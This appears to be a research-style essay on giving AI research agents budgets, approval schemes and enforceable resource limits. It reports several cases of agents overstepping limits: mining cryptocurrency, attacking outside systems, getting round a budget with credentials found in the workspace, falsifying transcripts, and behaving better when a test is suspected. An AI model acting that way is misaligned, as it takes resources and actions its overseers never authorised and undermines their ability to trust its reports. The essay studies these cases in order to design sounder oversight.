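An automatic score also means that people have already done part of the research. They decided that weak-to-strong supervision was worth studying, chose data to represent it and defined success. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are less neat. A separate benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, also named FrontierML, leaves more of this work to the agents, which develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), all five models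 fell below the benchmark's target in November 2026, despite having 12 hours and powerful GPUs.

A high score also doesn't show that the result is good in ways nobody measured. In the study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic rejected methods that damaged abilities it had listed in advance. It notes that the methods it accepted may have damaged abilities that weren't on the list.

Two rejected papers are also too little evidence to conclude that agents cannot speed up AI research much. Kirgis and colleagues say that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open questions. If most of it consists of improving known measures, agents could contribute a great deal without writing a good paper. The team's post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses Amdahl's law to argue for caution. The law says that the parts of a job that have not been sped up limit the speed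 of the whole. If agents do half of a project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project still takes 50.5% of the original time. If agents can do 95% of it that fast, it takes about 6%.

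## What is lost when an agent cannot acquire resources for itself?

Waiting for permission is one part of research that a faster agent does not speed up. An agent may plan an experiment in a minute, but if the reagent order then waits a week for approval, the agent's speed hardly matters. This is the practical argument for letting agents acquire resources themselves.

### The case for independent acquisition

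The people who write a budget have to guess what the work will need before anyone has seen results. In the catalyst search, nobody could have listed the ruthenium compound before the results of the tenth round pointed to it. Similarly, GPT-5 kept proposing chemicals that Ginkgo's staff did not stock. A budget based on earlier projects will tend to leave out resources that only the new project needs.

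Approval also takes time, and some opportunities don't last. A neighbouring lab's instrument may be free tonight but booked for the next month, or an unstable compound may decompose before a committee meets.

The principal may also wrongly refuse a request. The agent has seen every result of the campaign, while the group leader has read only a summary. The leader may judge the request by how similar projects turned out, which puts an unusual idea at a disadvantage. If the refusal is a mistake, nobody is likely to find out, because nobody runs the experiment.

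An agent that could take what it needed would avoid all of these losses, but most of the benefit comes from having the right resource soon, which a principal can provide in other ways. A larger grant helps when the group foresaw the kind of resource but underestimated the amount, such as 300 GPU-hours of simulation instead of 200. It would not provide the ruthenium compound, but spending authority would let the agent buy it and would remove most of the waiting. If a request exceeds the spending ceiling or falls outside the authorized purpose, the principal can limit the delay by deciding quickly. To use another group's instrument that is free tonight, the agent needs someone who can respond in time or a standing agreement between the two groups.

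Principals will still refuse some good requests by mistake. Independent acquisition would avoid those mistakes, but it would also bypass the correct refusals. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 80 would each do 1 unit of good and 20 would each do *c* units of harm. A principal who refuses 10% of the good requests and 90% of the bad ones gives up 8 units of good and prevents 18*c* of harm, so refusing is worthwhile if *c* is above 0.44. A principal who refuses half of each kind gives up 40 units and prevents 10*c*, so *c* has to be above 4. The case for doing without approval is therefore strongest when the principal judges badly and bad purchases do little harm, but in that situation the principal can raise the budget ceiling instead.

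### Sharing out supercomputers

Human scientists mostly rely on resources that others allocate, and they still do ambitious work. The LIGO collaboration, which first detected gravitational waves in 2015, processed data with computing time from the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment (XSEDE). This US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme gave researchers access to supercomputers around the country until 2022.

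XSEDE also offers unusually good evidence about what projects lose under tight resource limits. Funders usually give more to projects they expect to succeed, so comparing well-supplied and poorly supplied projects mixes the effect of resources with the quality of the projects. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) used the way XSEDE allocated its computing time to separate the two.

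1. Each quarter, researchers requested computing time and justified the amount with test runs.
2. A committee of about 60 computational scientists recommended how much each accepted project needed. The reviewers did not know how much time was available or what the other projects had requested.
3. Staff moved projects from overbooked machines to similar ones with more room.
4. A formula cut the recommendations to fit the supply. The only facts about a project that it used were the size of the recommendation and the share of the project's funding that came from the NSF.

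Two projects with the same recommendation and the same share of NSF funding could therefore receive different amounts because one applied when the machines were busier. Boudou and McKeon measured the fraction of the recommended time that each project received, holding constant the two facts in the formula as well as the project's field and starting year. The fraction was unrelated to the lead researcher's seniority, institution, earlier papers or citations, as it should be if the cuts had nothing to do with merit.

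Boudou and McKeon's sample has 711 projects, which produced an average of 6.4 papers each. The average project received 90% of its recommended amount, but a tenth received 59% or less. Receiving 10 percentage points more of the recommended amount led to about 15% more papers. Boudou and McKeon estimate that going from 59% to the full amount led to about 60% more papers.

Extra computing time also changed what researchers studied. With 10 percentage points more, a project's papers covered about 5% more distinct topics, and the topics were about 5% less popular among other XSEDE researchers. Most of the change came from the projects' more adventurous papers. The paper on the least popular topics covered even less popular ones, the broadest paper was broader, and the paper furthest from the researcher's earlier work was even further from it. There is weaker evidence that the paper on the newest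 topics covered even newer ones.

Journal quality did not change. The least-cited paper in each project received fewer citations, perhaps because fewer people work on unpopular topics, although Boudou and McKeon can't rule out that the papers were worse. The sample leaves out projects with no identifiable papers, so the estimates don't measure how often a cut kept a project from publishing anything.

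#### Refusals

The study measures the effect of the formula's cuts, which were smaller than the reviewers' own. Researchers requested 61.5 million units of computing time on average (a unit is roughly an hour on one processor core). The reviewers recommended 41.7 million, and the formula reduced this to 35.7 million. The study does not measure whether the reviewers were right to remove the first 20 million or so, which is the question that matters most for the argument about mistaken refusals.

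XSEDE accepted about 70% of applications in any quarter, and most rejected projects got in later, so a refusal usually meant only a delay. Scientists can also go to another funder. Boudou and McKeon cite research by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that winning a grant from the US National Institutes of Health increased a researcher's output only slightly, probably because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. A research group could let its agent draft an application to a second funder, and any money would come with that funder's permission. Independent acquisition adds something only when every legitimate source has refused, and those refusals are some evidence against the request.

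#### From scientists to agents

The XSEDE results suggest that a tight limit can cause losses that a principal doesn't notice. If an agent uses its last GPU-hours on the safest candidates, the group still gets a catalyst but never learns about the unusual idea the agent dropped. A group that wants such ideas could set aside part of the budget for them.

But the better-supplied scientists got their extra time through the same application process as everyone else. The study therefore supports larger grants, but it does not show that researchers benefit further from acquiring computers on their own.

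It is less clear that extra compute would make an agent more adventurous. Boudou and McKeon suggest that more resources may make scientists more willing to take career risks, but this effect may not apply to agents, which have no careers. Several of the agents described earlier left much of their money unspent, and others spent theirs on variations of one idea. Different instructions would probably have helped those agents more than a larger grant.

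### How much output depends on compute

A disagreement about Anthropic in November 2026 raised a similar question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

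Training compute is what a company uses to build its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI made the researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more of this experimental compute, which would then deserve part of the credit. Tadepalli used the formula

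*Y* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *Y* is the rate of progress in software, *L* is research labour by people or AI systems, and *C* is compute for experiments. All three are multiples of their current levels. If *L* and *C* both grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the growth in *Y*, measured on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. METR could still reasonably credit AI with the whole 80% if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given it more ideas to test.

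If labour is unchanged, the formula implies that a research agent with half the compute would produce 73% as much output (0.5^0.45), and one with double the compute would produce 137% as much (2^0.45).

#### Where the exponents come from

These percentages are rough. Tadepalli took the exponents from Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed them in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt was estimating how a reported fourfold rise in staff productivity would affect the pace of AI progress. His best guess was 0.55 and 0.45, but he called 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. Halving compute leaves 81% of output if the exponent on compute is 0.3, but only 62% if it is 0.7.

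Other writers in the same discussion used similar assumptions. Kwa (2026) used Greenblatt's exponents to estimate that tripling a company's compute raises its effective research input by about 1.6 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treated labour and compute as about equally important, which implies that halving compute would leave 71% of output. These figures agree because they come from similar guesses, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

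METR's investigation might have provided better evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. In any case, a company that can keep buying compute may not notice a shortage that an agent on a fixed budget would run into immediately.

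#### When one input cannot replace the other

The formula assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute. A researcher with fewer GPU-hours might choose experiments more carefully or test ideas on smaller models. Some work allows little substitution. For example, more thought will not let a simulation that takes a million processor-hours finish in half a million.

Economists describe the range of possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Kwa explains a general formula that includes it. With Greenblatt's numbers as the weights, it becomes

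*Y* = (0.55*L*^ρ + 0.45*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the formula Tadepalli used. At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other, and the scarcer one determines output. The table assumes labour stays the same and the two inputs start in balance.

| Compute for experiments | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 35% | 20% | 10% |
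| Half | 73% | 69% | 50% |
| Double | 137% | 129% | 100% |
| Ten times | 282% | 168% | 100% |

The first two cases hardly differ when compute halves or doubles, but they differ greatly when it changes tenfold. The last column also changes if the inputs start out of balance. An agent with more compute than it can use loses nothing when the group takes away the surplus, while an agent with plenty of ideas and too little compute could double its output by doubling its compute.

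Supercomputer users seem closer to the last column. Boudou and McKeon's estimate implies that projects given 59% of their recommended time produced about 62% as many papers as projects given all of it (1/1.6). The figure would be 59% if neither input could replace the other, and 79% under the formula with Greenblatt's exponents. Paper counts measure output only roughly, and these scientists had applied to XSEDE because their work needed enormous amounts of computing. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that an agent running large simulations would lose only a quarter of its output if it lost half its compute.

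Kwa concludes that faster programming can partly make up for slower work on other research tasks. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If programming had taken half of researchers' time, and nothing could replace the other half, the amount of code could at most have doubled. How far thinking can make up for missing experiments probably varies by field.

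#### When thinking also costs compute

A human scientist's salary and computing time usually come from different budgets, but an AI agent uses compute both to think and to run experiments. If one budget covers both and the principal halves it, *L* and *C* each fall by half, and so does output, because 0.5^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 = 0.5. The 73% figure applies only if the cut doesn't reduce the compute the agent uses to think.

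Output also depends on how the money is divided. If the costs of thinking and experiments are each proportional to the amount the agent buys, the formula gives the highest output when 55% of the money goes to thinking and 45% to experiments. An even split would lose only 0.5% of the possible output, but fixing the split at 90% for thinking and 10% for experiments would lose a third. Since nobody knows the right split in advance, a principal can avoid much of this loss by setting one total and letting the agent move money between the two.

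### The cost of asking

Having to stop and ask too often can slow an agent down, even if its budget is generous. How much this matters depends mainly on how long the agent works between requests.

If an agent running a six-month laboratory campaign stops six times for one-day reviews, the reviews add 6 days to about 182, or 3%, which few groups would notice. If each review takes a week, the delay grows to 23%. A committee that meets only once a quarter, as XSEDE's did, would keep a request waiting for about 45 days on average if requests arrived at random times. One such wait would lengthen the campaign by about 25%, however quickly the committee decides once it meets.

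Computational research can be much more sensitive to delay. In autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a language model. Each training run lasts exactly five minutes, so the agent can complete about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. If a person took an hour to review each run in advance, every experiment would take 65 minutes instead of 5. An eight-hour night would then produce seven results instead of about 100, and someone would have to stay awake to review the runs.

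#### Approving batches

The remedy is to approve many runs at once. If a review takes *r* minutes, a run takes *t* minutes and each review covers *k* runs, the work takes

1 + *r*/(*kt*)

times as long as it would without reviews. For one-hour reviews and five-minute runs, reviewing every 12 runs makes the work twice as slow. Reviewing every 120 runs, or ten hours of work, makes it only 10% slower.

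Longer batches also give mistakes more time to do damage. Let *h* be the small chance that any given run introduces a fault that makes the results worthless until the next review, such as an error in how the program reads its data. A fault wastes about half a batch on average, so the expected waste is *hkt*/2 minutes per run. The reviews themselves cost *r*/*k* minutes per run. The total is smallest when

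*k* = √(2*r*/(*ht*)).

If one run in a thousand introduces such a fault, the best batch size is about 155 runs, or 13 hours of work. At that size, reviews and wasted runs together add about 15% to the time. If an unnoticed fault did four times as much damage, the best batch would be half as long.

The agent chooses each of the 155 experiments after seeing earlier results, so it can't list them all in advance, and the principal has to approve a range of actions instead. Karpathy's setup is a simple example. The agent may change the training program but not the file that prepares the data, and every run has the same time limit. The Toronto chemists approved their agent's limits in much the same way.

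This works only if the actions in the range carry similar risks. A five-minute training run uses few resources and leaves the laboratory as it was, but using up the only sample of a rare mineral can't be undone. The group can leave routine runs in the batch and ask the agent to stop before it uses the mineral. The group can also review the next batch while the current one is running. If the plan doesn't depend on the last few results, the agent may not have to wait at all.

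#### Releasing a grant in stages

The same reasoning applies to money. In a staged grant, the principal sets a total and releases it in parts as results come in. Suppose the catalyst group has $5,000 for reagents, the approach has a 50% chance of being hopeless, and the first $1,000 of experiments will show whether it is. If the agent spends the whole grant regardless, the cost is $5,000. If the group releases the remaining $4,000 only after a promising start, the expected cost is $3,000 (1,000 + 0.5 × 4,000), so one review saves $2,000 on average.

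An agent that knew when to give up would save as much without any stages. But one of the agents that tried to write a research paper kept working for days on a project that had already failed. Until agents are better at stopping, a review is a low-effort way to make someone consider stopping.

Stages can cause trouble if they are too small. Researchers who build an instrument may have to order a part months before they need it, and they can't do so if the money arrives only after the previous part works. A principal can release money early for slow orders and leave, say, a tenth of each stage's budget for unplanned purchases. In the catalyst search, that would be $100 in the first stage and $400 in the second. The agent could then buy a little of the ruthenium compound at once and ask for more only if it worked.

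### Pressure for wider authority

Principals will have good reasons to keep raising these limits. In the formula with Greenblatt's exponents, if agents supply ten times as much labour while compute stays the same, output and the value of one additional GPU-hour both rise by a factor of about 3.5 (10^0.55). A limit that was sensible when people did all the work may therefore reduce output by much more as the agents improve.

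Cotra also describes how researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Labour or compute must therefore grow faster than before to sustain a faster pace of progress. A principal who holds an agent's budget constant should expect slower progress over time, even if the agent works as well as ever.

Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar about OpenAI, reports that top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At the $22 per agent-hour in Anthropic's April study, that would pay for more than 1,000 agent-hours, or about 44 agents running day and night. If a researcher had to approve every $100 of that spending, they would make 230 decisions a day, or about one every two minutes for eight hours. The researcher would soon ask for a higher threshold or stop reading the requests.

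OpenAI's figures also support widening agents' authority for some tasks and not others. The agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). A company could let agents check training runs with little supervision and still review their inference code closely.

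Competition makes this kind of restraint harder. A laboratory that reviews every five-minute run will fall far behind one that reviews nothing, and its managers may conclude that they have to give up oversight altogether. If it instead reviews runs in well-chosen batches, the disadvantage is closer to 15%, which it might accept to catch faults early.

The kind of authority the principal gives away also matters. A group can raise its agent's ceiling from $5,000 to $5 million and still close the account the next morning, but it may lose that power if it lets the agent administer the account, even when the balance is only $5,000. An increase can also have an expiry date, so that a limit the group raised to meet a deadline returns to its old level unless somebody renews it.

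## Do agents stay within the resources they are given?

When a group gives its agent more authority, it relies more on the agent to respect the remaining limits. In 2025 and 2026, several AI developers and a government institute described agents that had not respected their limits. These agents, few of which had run out of money, used supplied resources for the wrong purpose or used things that belonged to other people, often to finish a task.

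It helps to separate four behaviours, because they have different causes.

| Behaviour | Example from the catalyst search | Would a larger budget have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending by mistake | The agent forgets delivery charges and spends $5,200 of its $5,000 | Yes, if the error was small |
| Diverting supplied resources | It uses some of its GPU-hours for an unrelated project | No |
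| Taking outside resources | It runs simulations on a neighbouring group's computers without asking | Perhaps, if it was short of computing time |
| Working around a restriction to finish the task | It gets past the fee on a database to read a measurement it needs | Perhaps, if the group would have paid the fee |

One action can belong in two rows. For instance, an agent that evades a database fee also takes something from outside its budget. None of the four kinds of action is enough to show that an agent is seeking power, meaning that it builds up more resources than its task needs. Whether it is seeking power depends on what it does with the resources.

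Accidental overspending seems to be the smallest problem so far. Agents given budgets have more often left money unspent, and a payment system that refuses orders above the ceiling prevents most such errors. The closest example is probably GPT-5's plate design in Ginkgo's laboratory that exceeded the permitted reaction volume.

### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes what went wrong.

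While the AI agent ROME was being trained, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

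No one had prompted ROME to mine, and its tasks did not require it. ROME had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The mining diverted GPUs that the team had provided for training, which took computing power away from ROME's own training and raised the team's costs. A limit on GPU-hours might not have exposed the mining, because an hour of mining counts the same as an hour of training.

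#### Was the agent the cause?

The team concluded that the behaviour was an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools while training it with reinforcement learning. It is unclear what goal the mining served, because cryptocurrency does not help a program pass its tests. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen everything an agent did in a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing, so a useless habit can survive as long as it doesn't stop the agent from succeeding.

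There is also some room to doubt that ROME chose to mine. The timing would match just as well if the agent had unknowingly run code with a mining program hidden inside it, and the team had built training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. The logs are stronger evidence than the timing, but the team's account of the episode doesn't reproduce them. It also omits how much GPU time was lost and who would have received the coins. The team makes a good case that ROME's actions set off the traffic, but a weaker one that ROME was trying to earn money.

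The team responded by changing the training data. It collected and wrote examples of unsafe behaviour, then hid similar hazards in ordinary tasks. In one type of task, the agent edits code and could finish sooner by altering protected system files. The team also produced example solutions that avoided the hazards, to use in further training.

### Agents that would not give up

In the best-known case, agents attacked another company to find out how a test would score them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through one of OpenAI's internal services. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

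Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answer keys. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The agents took outside resources to work around a restriction. More computing time would not have made an impossible task possible. METR based its finding about motive on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. That is a lot of evidence, but the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

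#### An agent that looked for money

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems. The company found three of the incidents by searching its transcripts in July and the fourth in August.

The closest of these cases to an agent trying to acquire funds involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and eventually got into a real company's database.

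The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that an agent will seek money when it is useful for its task, as this agent did. However, the agent wanted the money for one purchase, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent will take resources as a means to an end, but not that this agent would have kept accumulating them.

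Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first thought this explained the incident, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A research agent might similarly treat every sign that a neighbour's idle instrument is free as permission to use it.

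Claude Opus 4.7 caused another of the incidents after assuming that a real company was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It responded better to information about permission, going ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original instructions had specified which systems Claude could use.

#### The UK institute's incident

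The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters for a cybersecurity test. Some of the agents then targeted real people and organisations. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during the test, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

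Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

AISI supplied the agents with an internet connection to use only for the exercise, but they used it to go after things that AISI had no power to grant. According to The Record, AISI urged caution in interpreting what happened, because its own choices in designing the test had enabled the incident "to some degree".

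A lack of instructions does not fully explain the agents' behaviour either. AISI said in a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that an agent sometimes acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### Smaller breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of cases in which Claude broke limits. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and found that they had minimal real-world effects.

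Most of them involved working around a restriction. Anthropic calls this "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The case of data behind a fee is probably the closest parallel to scientific work. A research agent will often find that a measurement it needs is in a database its group hasn't paid for. The agent could ask the group to buy access. If it takes the data without paying, it has exceeded its budget even though it spent no money.

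Some unintended actions don't involve resources. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. This was potentially harmful, but it fits none of the four behaviours because the agent neither exceeded a budget nor took anything. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and found that the tip had gone into their records as spam. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

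### Signs of improvement

Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built to resemble its own incidents. The exercise's only solution was outside the permitted area. The table shows these results alongside those from AISI's challenges.

| Test | Model | Share of runs or scenarios with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenges, with live internet access | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |
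| | Six other models together | 1.3% (1 of 79) |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The two tests count different actions, so their percentages can be compared only within each test. Mythos 5 did worst in both, and Anthropic describes it as an apparent outlier on related measures, so some of the improvement since then may reflect one unusually reckless model. Even so, a fall from about 80% to about 30% in the same exercise is large. Anthropic still finds the newer models' rate concerning.

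The main reason for caution is that the environment was simulated, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after saying so. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. On a real system, the models might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also look safer than it is. Suppose a model suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and followed the rules in all of those. It could break the rules in half of the remaining scenarios and still have an average violation rate of only 5% (0.1 × 0.5). A model can mention a possible test without changing what it does, but the average alone cannot rule out that it behaves better when it suspects one.

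Monitoring actual use avoids part of this problem. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (model outputs) and served the user's task rather than an independent goal. But a long campaign involves many completions. If each carried an independent 0.01% risk, an agent that produced 1,000 of them would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one such behaviour (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

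Correctly configured sandboxes have also contained models fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, automated monitors searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, although models made use of several configuration errors.

### From cybersecurity tests to laboratories

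The most serious of these cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which people had told a model to break into something and had switched off its usual safeguards. A group looking for a catalyst does neither. For this reason, Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. But milder behaviour has also appeared outside these tests. ROME was learning to write software, and some of the cases in Anthropic's October review arose during the company's internal use of Claude. In Meng and colleagues' AI research tests, Claude Opus 5 found an unmetered way to use other models even though it had a budget for paying for them.

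There is less evidence from laboratories, but it is more reassuring. When an injection was refused in the Toronto chemistry laboratory, the agent responded by asking the researchers. That was one agent in one campaign, and its tools gave it few ways to do anything else. Even 30 campaigns without a breach would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true breach rate were 10% per campaign, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 (0.9³⁰).

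The missing rate cannot be calculated from published incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, which it found again when it searched about 481 million transcripts. That is roughly one run in 69 million, whereas Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five at AISI. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity or reason to attack anything, while in AISI's challenges it had both. Searches can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did with one from January that was found seven months later. A useful rate for scientific agents would come from counting breaches in campaigns where the agent met a real obstacle and had a way around it.

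A larger budget would have made little difference in most of these cases. ROME would have had more GPUs to mine with, and the ExploitGym agents' tasks would still have been impossible. A research task can also be impossible without anyone having made a mistake. If none of the compounds available to the catalyst agent can meet the group's target, more reagents will only let it run more failed experiments, and an agent that treats failure as unacceptable will have more time to look for a way around the rules.

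The group can reduce that pressure by accepting "none of these compounds works" as a successful result and giving the agent a way to end the campaign early. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

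## How can a resource limit be enforced?

The catalyst group could tell its agent to spend no more than $5,000. That limit works only if the agent keeps the instruction in mind through a long campaign, adds up its costs correctly and chooses to obey. If the service that supplies the resource enforces the limit, it can refuse any order that exceeds it, whatever the agent remembers or intends. The instruction is still worth giving, since an agent cannot plan around a limit it doesn't know about.

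A service can limit only what passes through it. In RSIGym, the AI research environment with its own budget service, Claude Opus 5 got around the budget by using the separate account that paid for its own model. Meng and colleagues report that it found that account's credentials in its workspace and wrote small programs that checked its balance before and after each request. The balance didn't change. The agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, when a monitoring agent reported it and the team stopped the run. Keeping those credentials outside the workspace, behind a relay that reaches only the agent's own model, would have blocked this route.

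### The path of a request

Suppose the catalyst agent requests up to four hours on a graphics processor that costs $2 an hour. A well-designed service would handle the request in seven steps.

1. The agent sends the request with a key that the group issued for this campaign. The service looks up the key to find out whose budget it draws on.
2. The service checks the purpose. The group has approved certain simulation programs and machines, and the request must match them.
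3. The service works out the most the job can cost, $8, and checks that the campaign has that much left.
4. It sets the $8 aside and authorises this one job under a unique number. If the connection fails and the agent sends the request again, the service recognises the number and doesn't start a second job.
5. The machine runs the job and stops it after four hours if it hasn't finished.
6. The job takes three and a quarter hours, so the service charges $6.50 and releases the other $1.50.
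7. The service records the request, the decision and the cost in a ledger that the agent cannot alter.

The ledger should include refusals too, because a series of odd refused requests may mean that the agent is looking for a gap.

The purpose check is the weakest step because software cannot judge whether a calculation serves the catalyst search. Narrow permissions reduce this problem, since an agent that can run only one simulation program has little opportunity to train an unrelated model. In RSIGym, the people running an experiment can grant or withdraw each service, and can leave each setting open, restrict it to a few values or fix it.

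### Ten jobs and ten dollars

The order of these steps matters when an agent does several things at once. Suppose the campaign has $10 left and the agent submits ten $8 jobs simultaneously. If the service checks the balance first and subtracts each job's cost only when the job ends, every job passes the check and starts. Together they cost $80, which puts the campaign $70 over its limit. The agent may not have intended to overspend, since running experiments in parallel is often good practice.

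The remedy is to reserve the cost before a job starts. The service then calculates

available money = limit − charges so far − reservations.

The first job reserves $8 and leaves $2, so the service refuses the other nine. The service must check and reserve in one indivisible step. If it runs all ten checks before making any reservations, all ten jobs pass and can together exceed the budget.

RSIGym may have this fault, because Meng and colleagues say it records costs only after work is complete. Unless it also reserves money for jobs in progress, simultaneous jobs could exceed the budget. Stopping training when the money runs out limits the overspending but cannot recover what the jobs have already spent.

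#### When nobody knows the final cost

A simulation may finish in an hour or run indefinitely, so the simplest solution is to set a time limit, reserve enough of the budget for the whole period, and stop the simulation when the time is up. A length limit does the same for a request to a language model. If output costs $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words), an answer of at most 8,000 tokens costs no more than $0.20. The input costs extra, but the service can count its tokens in advance.

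Reserving each job's maximum cost can leave money unused. If jobs cost $2 on average but can cost $8, a campaign with $40 can start only five at once, although it could probably pay for about twenty. The service could instead reserve $2 for the first hour and another $2 before each further hour. The campaign could then start twenty jobs, but if all of them needed a second hour, there would be no money left for any of them. Hourly reservations therefore suit jobs that can save their progress and resume later. If a job would lose its progress when stopped, the service should reserve its maximum cost at the start.

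Some costs arise after the agent places an order. A supplier may add delivery or customs charges, and nobody can get the reagents back halfway through a reaction. For a $240 bottle of the ruthenium compound, the group could reserve $300 and require a person to approve anything above that. A fixed quote would be better if the supplier will give one.

Some jobs never report what they cost. The service should keep the money for such a job reserved until the machine's own records show that the job has stopped, and then charge for the time in those records. It should not release the money after a day without a report, because the job might still be running.

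Late billing data causes a similar problem. If a cloud provider reports usage an hour late, 50 machines at $2 an hour each can run up $100 in charges before the service receives the report. Without reservations, the service would have to begin shutting down work while at least $100 of the budget remained.

### Limits on things other than money

A limit on money does little to prevent actions that are cheap or free. Opus 5's unauthorised requests cost six cents, and submitting a form on a website usually costs nothing. Prices also change, so a $400 compute budget that buys 200 GPU-hours today would buy 400 if the price halved. The catalyst group might therefore set several limits rather than a limit on money alone.

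| Limit | Example | What a $5,000 ceiling could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 200 GPU-hours | Heavy use of university machines that don't bill the campaign |
| Experiments | 150 reactions | Cheap reactions that use up a scarce sample |
| Time | 60 days, with a pause after 12 hours without a person's attention | Work that continues after everyone has stopped following it |
| Network access | Two databases and one software library | Free access to any other website |

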